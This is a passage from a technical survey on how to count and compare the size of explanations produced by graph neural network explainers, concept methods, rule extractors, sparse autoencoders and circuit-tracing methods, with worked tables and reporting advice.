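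Amara and colleagues measure connectedness by dividing the number of pieces by the number of edges. They prefer low values because they consider connected explanations easier to understand. Ten edges in one piece score 0.1, and ten separate edges score 1. The number of pieces is easier to interpret than this ratio, which, like sparsity, depends on the size of the explanation. Three edges in one piece score 0.33, which looks much worse than 0.1 even though both explanations are fully connected. Twenty edges in two pieces score 0.1, the same as ten edges in one piece.

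Some explainers avoid the issue by returning only connected explanations, but this can make them longer or leave out something important. Zhang and colleagues describe a negative sentence whose important words were in two separate parts of the graph. SubgraphX, which has this restriction, would have needed at least three neutral words to bridge the gap and include "lameness". In the molecule where GStarX found the oxygen atoms, SubgraphX could capture only one NO₂ group, because including another would have meant selecting the atoms in between.

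Reporting the number of pieces is therefore better than requiring a single piece. Adding an element can make an explanation easier to read, as when a missing bond completes a ring. Without the nitrogen atom, the two oxygen atoms of an NO₂ group are separate pieces; adding it joins them into a group that a chemist would recognise.

When the GNN classifies single nodes, it also helps to say whether the explanation includes the node being classified. A fraud investigator starts from the suspicious transaction, so if the explanation is one connected piece three steps away, the investigator still has to work out how the two are related. The investigator would learn about a second piece from a report such as "six undirected edges in two pieces, one of which contains the transaction", but not from "six edges".

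## How to compare explainers fairly

If one explainer returns five edges for a graph and another returns 50, the longer explanation will usually do better on a sufficiency test, because the model gets more of its original input back. This doesn't show that the second explainer is better at finding the edges that matter. To compare the two, researchers have to hold something constant, and they have three main options:

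- **Equal sparsity:** every explainer keeps the same share of each input, and researchers compare faithfulness. Amara and colleagues describe this as the usual practice. One example is the paper on FlowX, an explainer that scores the routes along which information travels through a GNN.
- **Equal size:** every explainer keeps the same number of elements, and researchers again compare faithfulness.
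- **Equal faithfulness:** every explainer adds elements until its explanation passes the same test, and researchers compare how many elements it needed.

If one explainer is more faithful at every explanation size, on both small and large inputs, it should win under all three protocols. The choice of protocol matters most when one explainer is more faithful with short explanations and the other with long ones.

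### An example with two explainers

Suppose explainers X and Y score the edges of many graphs, each with 1,000 edges. The table shows how often the model keeps its prediction when it receives only the highest-scoring edges.

| Edges kept | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer X | 60% | 75% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Explainer Y | 30% | 55% | 80% | 90% | 95% |

At a sparsity of 0.90, each explanation has 100 edges, and Y scores 95 per cent to X's 84. With ten edges, X scores 75 per cent to Y's 55. This could happen if X is good at finding the few strongest edges but ranks the rest almost at random, while Y finds the right region of the graph but ranks the edges within it poorly. Both results are correct, but X is the better choice for someone who can use only about ten edges.

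The winner at a fixed sparsity also depends on the size of the graphs. Suppose the same percentages hold for smaller graphs. X and Y tie at 20 edges, which is a tenth of a 200-edge graph, so at a sparsity of 0.90 X wins on graphs with fewer than 200 edges and Y wins on larger ones. In general, the winner changes at

*n* = *k* / (1 − *s*)

where *n* is the number of edges in the graph, *k* is the size at which the explainers tie, and *s* is the sparsity. One paper could test X and Y on molecules, another could test them on social networks, and the two could report opposite winners at the same sparsity.

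When explainers are compared at equal faithfulness, which one gives the shorter explanation depends on the level of faithfulness required. To preserve 75 per cent of the predictions, X needs ten edges and Y needs between ten and 20. To preserve 90 per cent, Y needs 50 edges, and even 100 edges are not enough for X.

The table also shows how much the necessary size varies between graphs. If adding edges never turns a pass into a failure, the percentage at each size is the share of graphs for which that many edges are enough. The median graph therefore needs at most five edges from X and between six and ten from Y. But Y needs no more than 50 edges for nine graphs in ten, while X needs more than 100 for 16 per cent of graphs. A single average would hide the fact that X is better for a typical graph but worse for the difficult ones.

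### Comparisons at equal size

Amara and colleagues tested twelve explainers on ten public datasets, with 100 nodes to explain in each and five random seeds. They kept the top 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50 or 100 edges and used ten as the default. To combine the necessity and sufficiency tests, they took the harmonic mean of the two results:

Score = 2 × *N* × *S* / (*N* + *S*)

Here *N* and *S* are the shares of explanations that pass the necessity and sufficiency tests. The score is low if either share is low. An explainer with 0.9 for sufficiency and 0.2 for necessity scores 0.33, while one with 0.5 for both scores 0.5.

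Saliency, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in each node's features, was the best overall explainer on the real datasets when explanations had ten edges. It did especially well on necessity. Grad-CAM, PageRank and Occlusion, which removes one edge at a time, were better choices for sufficiency alone. Most of the explainers did well on sufficiency, but only three ever scored above 0.6 on necessity.

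The ranking was very different on synthetic graphs with planted patterns. PageRank came first there, although it scores edges only by their position relative to the node being explained and doesn't use the model. Saliency was among the worst at recovering the patterns. Amara and colleagues conclude that these synthetic tests are too simple, since an explainer can find a planted pattern just by choosing nearby edges. On the eBay transactions, GNNExplainer was by far the best.

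All the comparisons used top-*k*, so a change of cut-off rule didn't cause these reversals. They show how much a ranking can depend on the data and the test. Amara and colleagues did not repeat their experiments with a fixed sparsity or a threshold, so we can't tell from their results whether another rule would have produced different winners.

Kosan and colleagues plotted the sufficiency of seven factual explainers against the number of edges in the explanation. This is more informative than a result at one size because readers can look up the size they need and see whether the curves cross. No explainer led on every dataset. For example, RCExplainer, which looks for edges that keep supporting the prediction when other parts of the graph change, did very well on MUTAG but poorly on IMDB-B and Graph-SST2.

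Kosan and colleagues also summarize each explainer by averaging its sufficiency over all the sizes. This average can hide a crossing, since an explainer that is excellent at five edges and poor at 20 can score the same as one with the opposite pattern.

Explanations don't always become more sufficient as they grow. PGExplainer trains a small network to score edges, and on MUTAG the sufficiency of its explanations sometimes fell when an edge was added. The effect of an edge depends on which others the explanation already contains, but PGExplainer gives each edge a single score. An explanation might therefore pass a sufficiency test with six edges, fail with seven and pass again with eight. Anyone who reports the smallest passing size has to say whether it is the first size that passes or the size from which every larger explanation also passes.

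#### Where equal size breaks down

A fixed explanation size is a weak test when the inputs are small. Funke and colleagues randomly selected 300 nodes in CiteSeer and found that, with a two-layer GNN, half of them had a computation graph of seven nodes or fewer. If every explainer kept ten nodes, they would all return the entire computation graph for at least half of the sample, and the average would make them look more alike than they are. The short sentences in Graph-SST2 cause the same problem.

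Small inputs also make explanations look more stable. Kosan and colleagues ran each explainer several times with different random seeds and kept ten edges each time. They measured stability as the number of edges two explanations shared divided by the number that appeared in either. GNNExplainer scored 0.80 on AIDS, a set of molecules, but only 0.18 on IMDB-B. The average graph has about 16 edges in AIDS and 97 in IMDB-B. Two random sets of ten edges would score about 0.45 on a graph of the first size and 0.05 on one of the second, so graph size accounts for much of the difference.

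Some explainers don't produce explanations of every size. SubgraphX, for example, searches for a good connected piece of the graph rather than scoring edges one by one. To include it in their comparison, Kosan and colleagues took its 20 best pieces and scored each edge by how many of those pieces contained it. The ten highest-scoring edges may not be the ones SubgraphX would have chosen if asked for a ten-edge explanation. A fair test of such an explainer should also include the explanations it returns by default.

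### Comparisons at equal faithfulness

ZORRO holds faithfulness constant. The user chooses a target, such as 0.85, and ZORRO keeps adding the node or feature that raises faithfulness most until the explanation reaches that target. Funke and colleagues define faithfulness as how often the prediction stays the same when the unselected part of the input is filled in at random.

Their results for one type of GNN on Cora show how the size depends on the target. The table lists effective sizes calculated from the entropies they report.

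| Target | Nodes | Features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.80 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| 0.90 | 4.0 | 8.4 |
| 0.98 | 4.9 | 14.7 |

Raising the target from 0.80 to 0.90 takes between two and three extra features, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.98 takes about six. An explainer that looks concise at one target may therefore not be concise at a slightly higher one, so it is safer to compare explainers at several targets.

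Errors in the faithfulness estimate can also make explanations longer. ZORRO usually tried 100 random fillings for each candidate and, with a faithfulness target of 0.85, selected about seven features. With only ten fillings, it selected about 81. Funke and colleagues checked those longer explanations with 100 fillings and measured a faithfulness of only 0.80. Ten fillings probably weren't enough to tell useful features from useless ones. Researchers should therefore retest every explanation on new random fillings before comparing sizes.

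ZORRO also has an advantage in this comparison because it directly optimises the score that Funke and colleagues use to judge it. They therefore included other tests, such as replacing everything outside the explanation with zeros. ZORRO usually did well on that test too.

#### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explainers suit a comparison at equal faithfulness because a counterfactual succeeds only if it changes the prediction. Kosan and colleagues tested three of them on whole graphs. RCExplainer has a counterfactual version that deletes edges, CF² can look for either factual or counterfactual explanations, and CLEAR uses a neural network to generate an altered graph. Each cell of the table gives the share of graphs whose prediction changed, then the mean number of edge changes for those graphs.

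| Dataset | Average edges per graph | RCExplainer | CF² | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 20 | 60%, 1.1 | 10%, 1.0 | 45%, 17.2 |
| AIDS | 16 | 9%, 1.0 | 2%, 5.3 | 16%, 164.9 |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 28%, 1.0 | 19%, 8.6 | 4%, 218.6 |

CLEAR had the highest success rate on AIDS, but it made about 165 changes to graphs that average 16 edges. Most of these must have been additions. Since 16 atoms have only 120 possible connections, either CLEAR succeeded mainly on larger molecules or the figure includes each connection twice, once in each direction. Either way, no chemist could use an explanation that replaces the molecule with a completely different graph.

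A small mean size can also be misleading if an explainer fails on the difficult cases. On MUTAG, CF² needed an average of 1.0 changes, slightly fewer than RCExplainer, but it succeeded for only 10 per cent of the molecules, compared with 60 per cent for RCExplainer. RCExplainer could match that average by returning explanations only for molecules that need one change.

When explainers fail on some graphs, we can compare the sizes of two explainers' explanations only on the graphs that both explained, or we can count each failure as longer than any successful explanation and report the median. With the second method, all three explainers would have a median of "none found" on the AIDS dataset, which describes their performance better than "one change".

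A longer counterfactual can be more useful than the shortest one that changes the prediction. For one mutagenic molecule, RCExplainer changed the prediction by removing one bond, while CF² removed three, which eliminated the whole NO₂ group. Kosan and colleagues showed the results to several chemists, who preferred the longer explanation because it removed a group they recognised.

Small changes can also produce molecules that don't make chemical sense. In Mutagenicity, a larger set of molecules, if RCExplainer's altered molecules had resembled the originals, about 233 would have been in one piece, but only 70 were. For CF², the expected number was about 207, but none were in one piece. If chemists need realistic molecules, researchers should exclude unrealistic ones before comparing sizes. Otherwise, an explainer could rank best by breaking molecules apart.

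### Evidence on whether the measure changes the ranking

In an appendix, Kosan and colleagues repeated their comparison of counterfactual explainers using sparsity as the measure, and concluded that the same explainers still led. For single nodes, CF-GNNExplainer beat CF² on two datasets and tied on the third. For whole graphs, RCExplainer had the highest sparsity on three of the five datasets where it had a competitor, tied on MUTAG, and lost on AIDS. This is evidence that changing the measure doesn't usually change the winner.

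However, agreement between the two measures was to be expected here, because RCExplainer nearly always changed exactly one edge, the minimum for a successful counterfactual. Mean size and mean sparsity can rank two explainers differently only if each explainer gives the shorter explanation for at least one input, as the earlier two-graph example showed.

The AIDS result is weak evidence that sparsity and the number of changes can rank explainers in opposite orders. CF² had a higher sparsity than RCExplainer (0.99 against 0.91), but it made 5.25 changes on average and RCExplainer made one. The two CF² figures are hard to reconcile, because 5.25 deletions at a sparsity of 0.99 would imply graphs with about 525 edges, and the average is 16. One of the figures is probably wrong, or they describe different things.

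Sparsity also made CLEAR look much better than it was. CLEAR scored 0.66 on AIDS despite its 165 changes, because the formula ignores added edges.

#### Equal sparsity on citation networks

Funke and colleagues provide clearer evidence that controlling size can matter. They first compared explainers using each one's default masks. For one type of GNN on Cora, GNNExplainer had a faithfulness of 0.71 and the simple gradient method had 0.15, no better than an empty explanation. When they converted both methods' soft masks to hard masks of equal sparsity, the gradient method scored higher, with 0.89 against 0.86 at a sparsity of 0.5 and 0.80 against 0.72 at 0.7.

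The change isn't due only to size, because hard masks also avoid the distortion that fractional scores can cause. But the default comparison would have led a reader to reject the gradient method, which looks like the better of the two at equal sparsity.

On CiteSeer, the ranking of the same two explainers reversed between two levels of sparsity. With the same type of GNN, the gradient method led by 0.84 to 0.82 at a sparsity of 0.5, but GNNExplainer led by 0.71 to 0.67 at 0.7. Chance could partly explain these small gaps. The explanations also differed in size. GNNExplainer scores edges, and after conversion to nodes, its explanations at a sparsity of 0.7 had an effective size of about 3.5 nodes, compared with 2.9 for the gradient method.

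Equal sparsity also left far more features than anyone could read. At a sparsity of 0.7, the explainers kept about 430 features on Cora and 1,111 on CiteSeer. ZORRO reached a faithfulness of 0.97 on both datasets with about 15 features on Cora and 13 on CiteSeer. Comparing explainers at equal sparsity therefore helps in choosing between two ways of selecting several hundred features, but it doesn't show which explainer would be better at selecting 15.

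Size also affected the ranking in a test with planted patterns. In a synthetic graph where each pattern was a house with five nodes, Funke and colleagues kept exactly five nodes from each explainer with soft masks. ZORRO determined its own size, typically about two nodes at a target of 0.85. It had the highest precision, the share of selected nodes that belong to the house, at 0.95. But its accuracy, which also counts the nodes it missed, was 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the best gradient method. ZORRO couldn't find all five nodes of a house by selecting two, and the other explainers were given the right number in advance.

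#### A comparison at matched sizes

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, compared GNNExplainer with SubgraphX by matching the size of their explanations separately for each graph. They counted the directed edges that SubgraphX selected and kept the same number from GNNExplainer. They then removed each explanation and checked whether the prediction changed.

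GNNExplainer changed significantly more predictions than SubgraphX in seven of the nine completed combinations of dataset and GNN, and the other two showed no clear difference. For one type of GNN on Mutagenicity, its lead was about 7 percentage points, but the two explainers did not clearly differ on any sufficiency measure for that combination. Di Mauro and colleagues decline to rank the two overall, partly because their aims differ. SubgraphX selects nodes and has to include every edge between them, while GNNExplainer can select the same number of edges from anywhere in the graph.

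Most of the paper is about a different source of unfairness, which is how edges are removed. Suppose a GNN layer averages the messages from a node's three neighbours, giving each a weight of 1/3. If researchers delete two of the edges and recalculate the average, the remaining neighbour's weight rises to 1. If they only block the two messages, that weight stays at 1/3. Both operations count as removing edges, but they can give different predictions.

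Di Mauro and colleagues ranked the edges once for each of two kinds of removal, then tested both rankings with both kinds. Each ranking did better on the kind of removal it was designed for in nine of 11 combinations, and in all 11 when they treated the two directions of each edge as one element. So even when explanations are the same size, a comparison can favour an explainer that defines removal in the same way as the test.

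Their main score is also less informative about short explanations. It summarises the effect of removing 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of the directed edges. An average-sized discussion in REDDIT-B has 498 edges, so even the first step removes the equivalent of about 50, and an explainer gets no separate credit for ranking the ten most important edges first.

### How to recover counts from published figures

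Many papers report only sparsity, but readers can often estimate how long the explanations were. This is easiest when a paper uses the same sparsity for every input. Each explanation is then the same fraction of its input, so the median explanation size is the median input size times that fraction, apart from rounding. The same works for the mean and the maximum.

Funke and colleagues list the sizes of the computation graphs for 300 nodes in each of four networks. The table shows how many nodes an explainer would keep at a sparsity of 0.7.

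| Network | Median computation graph | Largest computation graph | Nodes kept, median | Nodes kept, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 7 | 137 | 2 | 41 |
| Cora | 19 | 213 | 6 | 64 |
| PubMed | 32 | 527 | 10 | 158 |
| Amazon (products) | 708 | 6,428 | 212 | 1,928 |

In the three citation networks, the median explanation is short enough to read, but the longest in each has at least 41 nodes. In the Amazon network, even the median explanation has more than 200 nodes.

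The same conversion from sparsity to edge count works for the horizontal axis of a plot of faithfulness against sparsity. For an average DD graph, an axis from 0.5 to 0.9 covers explanations with about 358 down to 72 edges, so the plot doesn't show how faithful ten-edge explanations are.

Converting size to sparsity is harder than the reverse. Kosan and colleagues suggest that readers can obtain sparsity from their size curves by dividing the explanation's size by the number of edges in the graph. That works for one graph, but each point on a curve averages over the whole dataset. The point for ten edges includes small graphs, where ten edges are nearly the whole graph, and large ones, where they are a tiny share, so it doesn't correspond to a single level of sparsity.

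#### When sparsity varies

If the explainer chooses its own size, sparsity varies between inputs, and multiplying two averages can give a very wrong answer. The exact relationship is

Mean size = mean share kept × mean input size + covariance

where the covariance measures whether the share kept tends to rise or fall as inputs get larger. Suppose an explainer returns ten edges for a graph with 20 edges and ten for a graph with 1,000. The shares are 0.50 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.255, and the mean input has 510 edges. Multiplying them gives 130 edges, although both explanations have ten. The covariance is −120, but papers almost never report it.

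Rounding also causes trouble when sparsity is high. A published sparsity of 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, so the explanation could keep between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent of the edges. In a graph with 1,000 edges, that is between 5 and 15 edges.

Kosan and colleagues report sparsity and size separately, so their counterfactual results for single nodes illustrate both problems. Size here is the mean number of edges deleted.

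| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer, sparsity | CF-GNNExplainer, size | CF², sparsity | CF², size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.52 | 4.55 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.95 | 1.42 | 0.58 | 7.00 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.99 | 1.37 | 0.99 | 4.24 |

CF-GNNExplainer had its highest sparsity on BA-Shapes but its shortest explanations on Tree-Cycles. On BA-Shapes, CF-GNNExplainer and CF² had the same sparsity to two decimal places, although CF² deleted three times as many edges. CF² also changed the prediction for more nodes, 75 per cent compared with 63 per cent. Readers therefore need both the success rate and the size to choose between them.

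For BA-Shapes, estimating the number of deletions from sparsity alone gives about eight times the actual number for CF-GNNExplainer. The estimate is 11 deletions, which is 0.01 times 1,106, the average number of edges in a computation graph according to the *CF-GNNExplainer* paper. It is too high partly because of rounding, and probably also because nodes with small computation graphs lower the average sparsity.

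When a paper reports both size and sparsity, dividing the size by the share changed helps check which inputs the averages cover. On PROTEINS, RCExplainer deleted one edge in each successful case and had a sparsity of 0.94, so the share changed was 0.06. Dividing 1 by 0.06 suggests graphs with about 17 edges, while the dataset average is 73. RCExplainer succeeded for only 4 per cent of the proteins, and these were probably smaller than most. The figure of 17 exaggerates the difference somewhat, because averaging ratios gives the smallest graphs extra weight.

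### What to report

Researchers who have saved each explainer's scores can apply several cut-offs to them without running the explainer again. They only have to rerun the model on the resulting explanations. This makes it cheap to compare explainers at equal size, equal sparsity and equal faithfulness on the same data, and so to test directly whether the protocol changes the ranking. A useful set of results would include:

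- **The median size and the upper tail.** For example, "a median of six undirected edges, and no more than 14 for 90 per cent of graphs" is much more informative than a mean of eight. If an explainer fails on some inputs, the share of failures belongs next to these numbers.
- **Results by input size.** Separate figures for graphs with fewer than 50 edges, 50 to 500, and more than 500 would show whether explanations get longer on larger graphs, and whether a different explainer leads on each group.
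- **The denominator of any ratio.** For single nodes, this means saying whether the total covers the computation graph or the entire graph, whether it counts each edge once or twice, and how large it typically is.
- **Faithfulness at each size.** The sizes should include the reading budget and some smaller values, such as 1, 3, 6 and 10 edges. Random selection at the same sizes gives a baseline. If a paper reports both sufficiency and necessity, each needs its own curve, because different explainers may lead on them.
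- **The way the test removes elements.** Deleting an edge, blocking its message and replacing a feature with a random value can all give different scores, so every explainer in the comparison has to face the same operation.

In the example with X and Y, a paper could report that with ten edges X preserves 75 per cent of predictions and Y preserves 55 per cent, that they tie at 20 edges, and that Y preserves more above 20. A fraud investigator with time to read six edges and an engineer who passes 100 edges to another program could then choose different explainers from the same results.

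## Counting concepts, rules and circuit parts

When the input is a graph, it determines how many edges an explanation can choose from. When an explanation consists of concepts, rule conditions or parts of a model, the number available depends instead on the list a researcher wrote, the vocabulary a program generated, or the size of the network. Any of these can grow a hundredfold while the input, the prediction and the explanation stay the same.

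### Concepts

Canizales and colleagues explained image classifiers using lists of 150, 200 or 300 concepts, depending on the model. They looked for two kinds of explanation, both without redundant concepts. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all other concepts are erased from the model's internal representation of the image. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. For some images of ships, "harbour" was enough by itself to preserve the prediction, while one contrastive explanation combined "bay" with a negative score for "countryside".

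They measure an explanation's size by counting its concepts. A sparsity ratio would be misleading here, because a two-concept explanation has a sparsity of 0.987 with the list of 150 concepts and 0.993 with the list of 300. The model with the longer list would look more concise even if all the explanations were equally long.

The number of explanations matters too, because one image can have thousands. For photos that one model correctly labelled as cars, one of the search methods found an average of 548 abductive explanations per image. For satellite images of lakes that another model misclassified as pasture, the average was over 10,000. Canizales and colleagues therefore looked for a few explanations that apply to many images. In most of the groups they tested, ten or fewer explanations covered every image. Ten explanations with two concepts each would still give an analyst up to 20 concepts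 to read.

Explanations with one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than longer ones, and Canizales and colleagues conclude that there is no need to search for long ones. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because one of the three search methods was limited to two concepts, and a longer explanation applies to another image only if more concepts have matching signs there. The result is a good reason to read the short explanations first, but explaining an image whose smallest sufficient set has five concepts still takes all five. Short explanations can also be strange. Two of the most widely applicable explanations for one model's "annual crop" label were "fairy" and "coal".

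### Concepts per image and concepts in total

In *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, Wang, Tan and Wang (2024) introduce an explainer called PACE and distinguish sparsity from parsimony. *Sparsity* is the share of concepts with a score near zero for one image. *Parsimony* depends on how many concepts are in the whole list, and fewer is better.

In one small example, there are four concepts and each of three images uses only one, so the sparsity is 0.75. But the fourth concept is an average of the other three, so the list is longer than it needs to be. In a second example, there are three concepts and each image uses two. The sparsity is only 0.33, but no concept is redundant.

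Their results on photos of flowers show why the length of the list matters. The last column of the table is the number of available concepts multiplied by the share not near zero.

| Explainer | Concepts available | Sparsity | Active concepts per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 768 | 0.54 | 353 |
| PACE | 100 | 0.48 | 52 |
| CRAFT | 100 | 0.29 | 71 |

LIME has the highest sparsity and by far the most active concepts. Some of the difference comes from the threshold, which is 0.1 divided by the number of concepts. A score of 0.0005 therefore counts as active for LIME but as near zero for PACE. LIME's "concepts" are just the 768 dimensions of the model's internal representation, which may not mean anything to a person. Even PACE's 52 active concepts are well above the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommended.

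The total number of concepts determines how much a reader has to learn, and the number active in each image determines how much they have to read. Someone who reviews 200 flower photos with PACE has to learn 100 concepts once, but read about 10,400 concept scores. Wang and colleagues, not the explainer, chose the total of 100, after finding that shorter lists missed important concepts and longer ones became redundant.

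### Rules

In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) turn explanations of single nodes into rules for the whole model. The model is a simplified GNN that scores each class by adding up weighted features from a node and its neighbourhood. In a citation network, each element of an explanation is one word in one paper. Keeping all of these word-paper pairs guarantees the predicted label, no matter which others are deleted.

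The table gives the sizes of these explanations, followed by the number and length of the rules.

| Dataset | Median size | Mean size | Maximum size | Rules | Mean conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 2 | 4.0 | 31 | 6 | 2.50 |
| Cora | 32 | 67.4 | 2,426 | 77 | 8.05 |
| CiteSeer | 35 | 61.7 | 1,238 | 72 | 9.49 |
| PubMed | 292 | 629.2 | 45,288 | 31 | 4.21 |

On PubMed, the mean explanation size is 629, more than twice the median, because a few nodes with many connections have very large explanations. The mean is therefore not representative of those nodes or of the typical one.

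These explanations contain nothing redundant, but they may not be the shortest possible. The program starts with every word in the neighbourhood and goes through them in a fixed order, deleting each one the explanation doesn't need. A different order could leave fewer words.

Cavalcante and Rocha get rules by training a decision tree to predict the model's label from the explanations. Each path through the tree is a rule. One condition in a rule might require that a paper one citation away contributes the word "insulin" to the explanation.

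#### Rule length and the size of the rule set

Two methods can have similar average rule lengths but differ greatly in how much there is to read. On the Cora dataset, the new method's rules have about eight conditions each, compared with nine for LogicXGNN, an earlier method. But LogicXGNN produces 318 rules and the new method produces 77, so the full set contains about 3,000 conditions for LogicXGNN and 620 for the new method. The new method's rules also agree with the model more often, on 90.7 per cent of test nodes compared with 78.6 per cent for LogicXGNN.

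Most readers could stop after the ten most widely applicable rules, which cover 80 per cent of the nodes in Cora, compared with 35 per cent for LogicXGNN. If those ten rules are of average length, they contain about 80 conditions in total.

A ratio gives a misleading ranking here as well. A condition can refer to any word at a distance of zero, one or two citations, so there are 3 × 1,433 = 4,299 possible conditions for Cora and 3 × 500 = 1,500 for PubMed. The average Cora rule is almost twice as long as the average PubMed rule, but it has a slightly higher sparsity (0.998 compared with 0.997).

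The rule counts leave out some of the work of checking a rule, because each condition depends on whether a word belongs to a node's *explanation*, not just whether the word is present. Checking a four-condition rule on a PubMed paper therefore requires that paper's own explanation, which typically has 292 elements. A program can look up the four words, but a person who wants to know why they belong to the explanation has to go back to the longer list.

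### The size of a model and the factors behind one decision

An auditor may need to read all 77 rules for Cora, while someone interested in one paper needs only the rule that applies to it. Sun and colleagues make the same distinction for models that use tabular data, such as credit records. Their *Sparse Explanation Value* (SEV) counts the factors behind a single decision, however large the model is.

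SEV compares a person with a reference, such as the average applicant or the average among people who got the opposite decision. There are two versions:

- **SEV⁻** is the smallest number of the person's features that have to change to the reference values to reverse the decision.
- **SEV⁺** starts from the reference and is the smallest number of the person's own values that are enough to produce the person's decision.

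In one example, a model rates an applicant as high-risk. The applicant rents a home, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and has a high-school education. The reference has a mortgage, a loan of $5,000 to $10,000 and a bachelor's degree, and is rated low-risk. Giving the reference the applicant's loan amount is enough to make it high-risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. But giving the applicant the reference's loan amount doesn't reverse the decision unless housing or education changes too, so SEV⁻ is 2.

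Sun and colleagues tested whether short explanations require a small model. The table shows three versions of logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, on a dataset for predicting income.

| Training method | Weights equal to zero | Mean SEV⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty that pushes weights to zero | 87.9% | 1.95 |
| Penalty that shrinks weights without removing them | 0.09% | 2.30 |
| Training for a low SEV⁺ | 0% | 1.00 |

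The model with the shortest explanations has no zero weights. Sun and colleagues report that training for a low SEV⁺ reduces accuracy by a negligible amount. The share of zero weights helps someone who has to inspect the whole model, but it doesn't measure how many factors were enough for one decision.

#### How the reference affects the count

SEV depends on the reference, although it has no denominator to inflate. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, explain one credit decision with four variants of SEV⁻ and get counts of 3, 2, 3 and 1. The last variant is for decision trees, so the reference may not be the only difference. They find that SEV⁻ tends to be lower when the reference is further from the person, because each change is then larger.

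A lower count can therefore come with a less believable explanation, like the one about the teenage loan applicant who had worked full-time for ten years. In the paper's example, changing one feature gives a 21-year-old a 15-year credit history. Anyone who reports SEV should describe the reference and check that a person with the changed features could exist.

The search for an SEV can also fail. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Sun and colleagues ruled out changes to age and gender. For 34 per cent of cases, no combination of the remaining changes reversed the prediction, and the average of 3.2 features excludes those cases.

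### Active features and dictionary size

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Each number is hard to interpret because it can be involved in many unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activations as a few active *features* from a much larger dictionary.

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, train an encoder and a decoder on the activations of an image model. The encoder gives every feature in a dictionary a score and sets negative scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's own list of numbers by its score and adds the results to reconstruct the activations. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the scores, which pushes most scores to zero. In one image of a ball pit, the active features included ones that the method named "colorful", "spheres" and "fence".

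Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 100 active features for a token. With a dictionary of 16,384 features, the sparsity is

1 − 100 / 16,384 = 99.4 per cent

With a dictionary of 1,048,576 features, it is

1 − 100 / 1,048,576 = 99.99 per cent

With either dictionary, the reader has 100 features to inspect per token. If the larger dictionary had the same fraction of its features active as the smaller one, 6,400 would be active. The active features change from token to token, so a 50-token prompt can have up to 5,000 different features to inspect, or fewer if some are active on several tokens.

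Dictionary size still matters because a larger dictionary takes more work to train and label, and its features may be more specific. But neither a large dictionary nor a low count guarantees that the features make sense. Rao and colleagues note that sparsity alone doesn't ensure that a feature matches a human concept. A reader might read 20 well-named features faster than five with no clear meaning.

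### Circuits

Active features show what a model represents, but not how it uses that information. A *circuit* is the set of internal parts and connections that carry out a task. Its size can mean the number of parts (nodes) or the number of connections (edges), and the two can differ greatly.

#### Tracing circuits in a production model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method Anthropic developed for finding circuits in its models. It uses a model similar to a sparse autoencoder to predict the outputs of some of the language model's layers. The dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku had between 300,000 and 30 million features. About a hundred features are active at each token, so 99.97 per cent of features are inactive in the smallest dictionary and 99.9997 per cent in the largest.

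The method produces a graph for one prompt. Its nodes include each active feature at each token, and its edges show how strongly one node affects another. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so a pruning program removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour.

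Ameisen and colleagues describe their pruning with ratios, but they also count what remains, often hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The counts are much more informative to a reader, because the same ratio can leave graphs of very different sizes. If a hundred features are active at each token and pruning keeps a tenth of them, about 200 feature nodes remain for a 20-token prompt and 2,000 for a 200-token prompt.

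The published diagrams are much smaller because researchers group related features by hand. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but for this prompt it matters only that the word starts with D, so the researchers show them as one box. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked for every case. To judge the size of the explanation, readers need both the number of boxes and the number of features inside them.

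Some of the computation is also missing from the count. The graph includes *error nodes*, which stand for what the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and the method doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier tokens. A graph could be small because the task is simple or because much of the computation happens in the parts it doesn't explain.

#### Training models to have small circuits

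In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so "sparse" here describes the model rather than the explanation. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

A program finds a circuit by searching for the smallest set of nodes that can do a task with a given error, while every other node stays fixed at its average value. Each node is a single unit, such as a neuron or a channel that carries information between layers. Each edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

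The paper's main measure is the geometric mean of the number of edges in a circuit over 20 simple tasks. Circuits in a weight-sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well, when both circuits had to reach the same error. This ratio compares the number of edges, not the share of each network that the circuits use. The geometric mean hides some of the variation between tasks. A model with circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges has the same geometric mean as one with two circuits of 100 edges, although only the first has a circuit that someone could read quickly.

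One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges, and a person can follow it step by step. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies the second signal to the end of the text.

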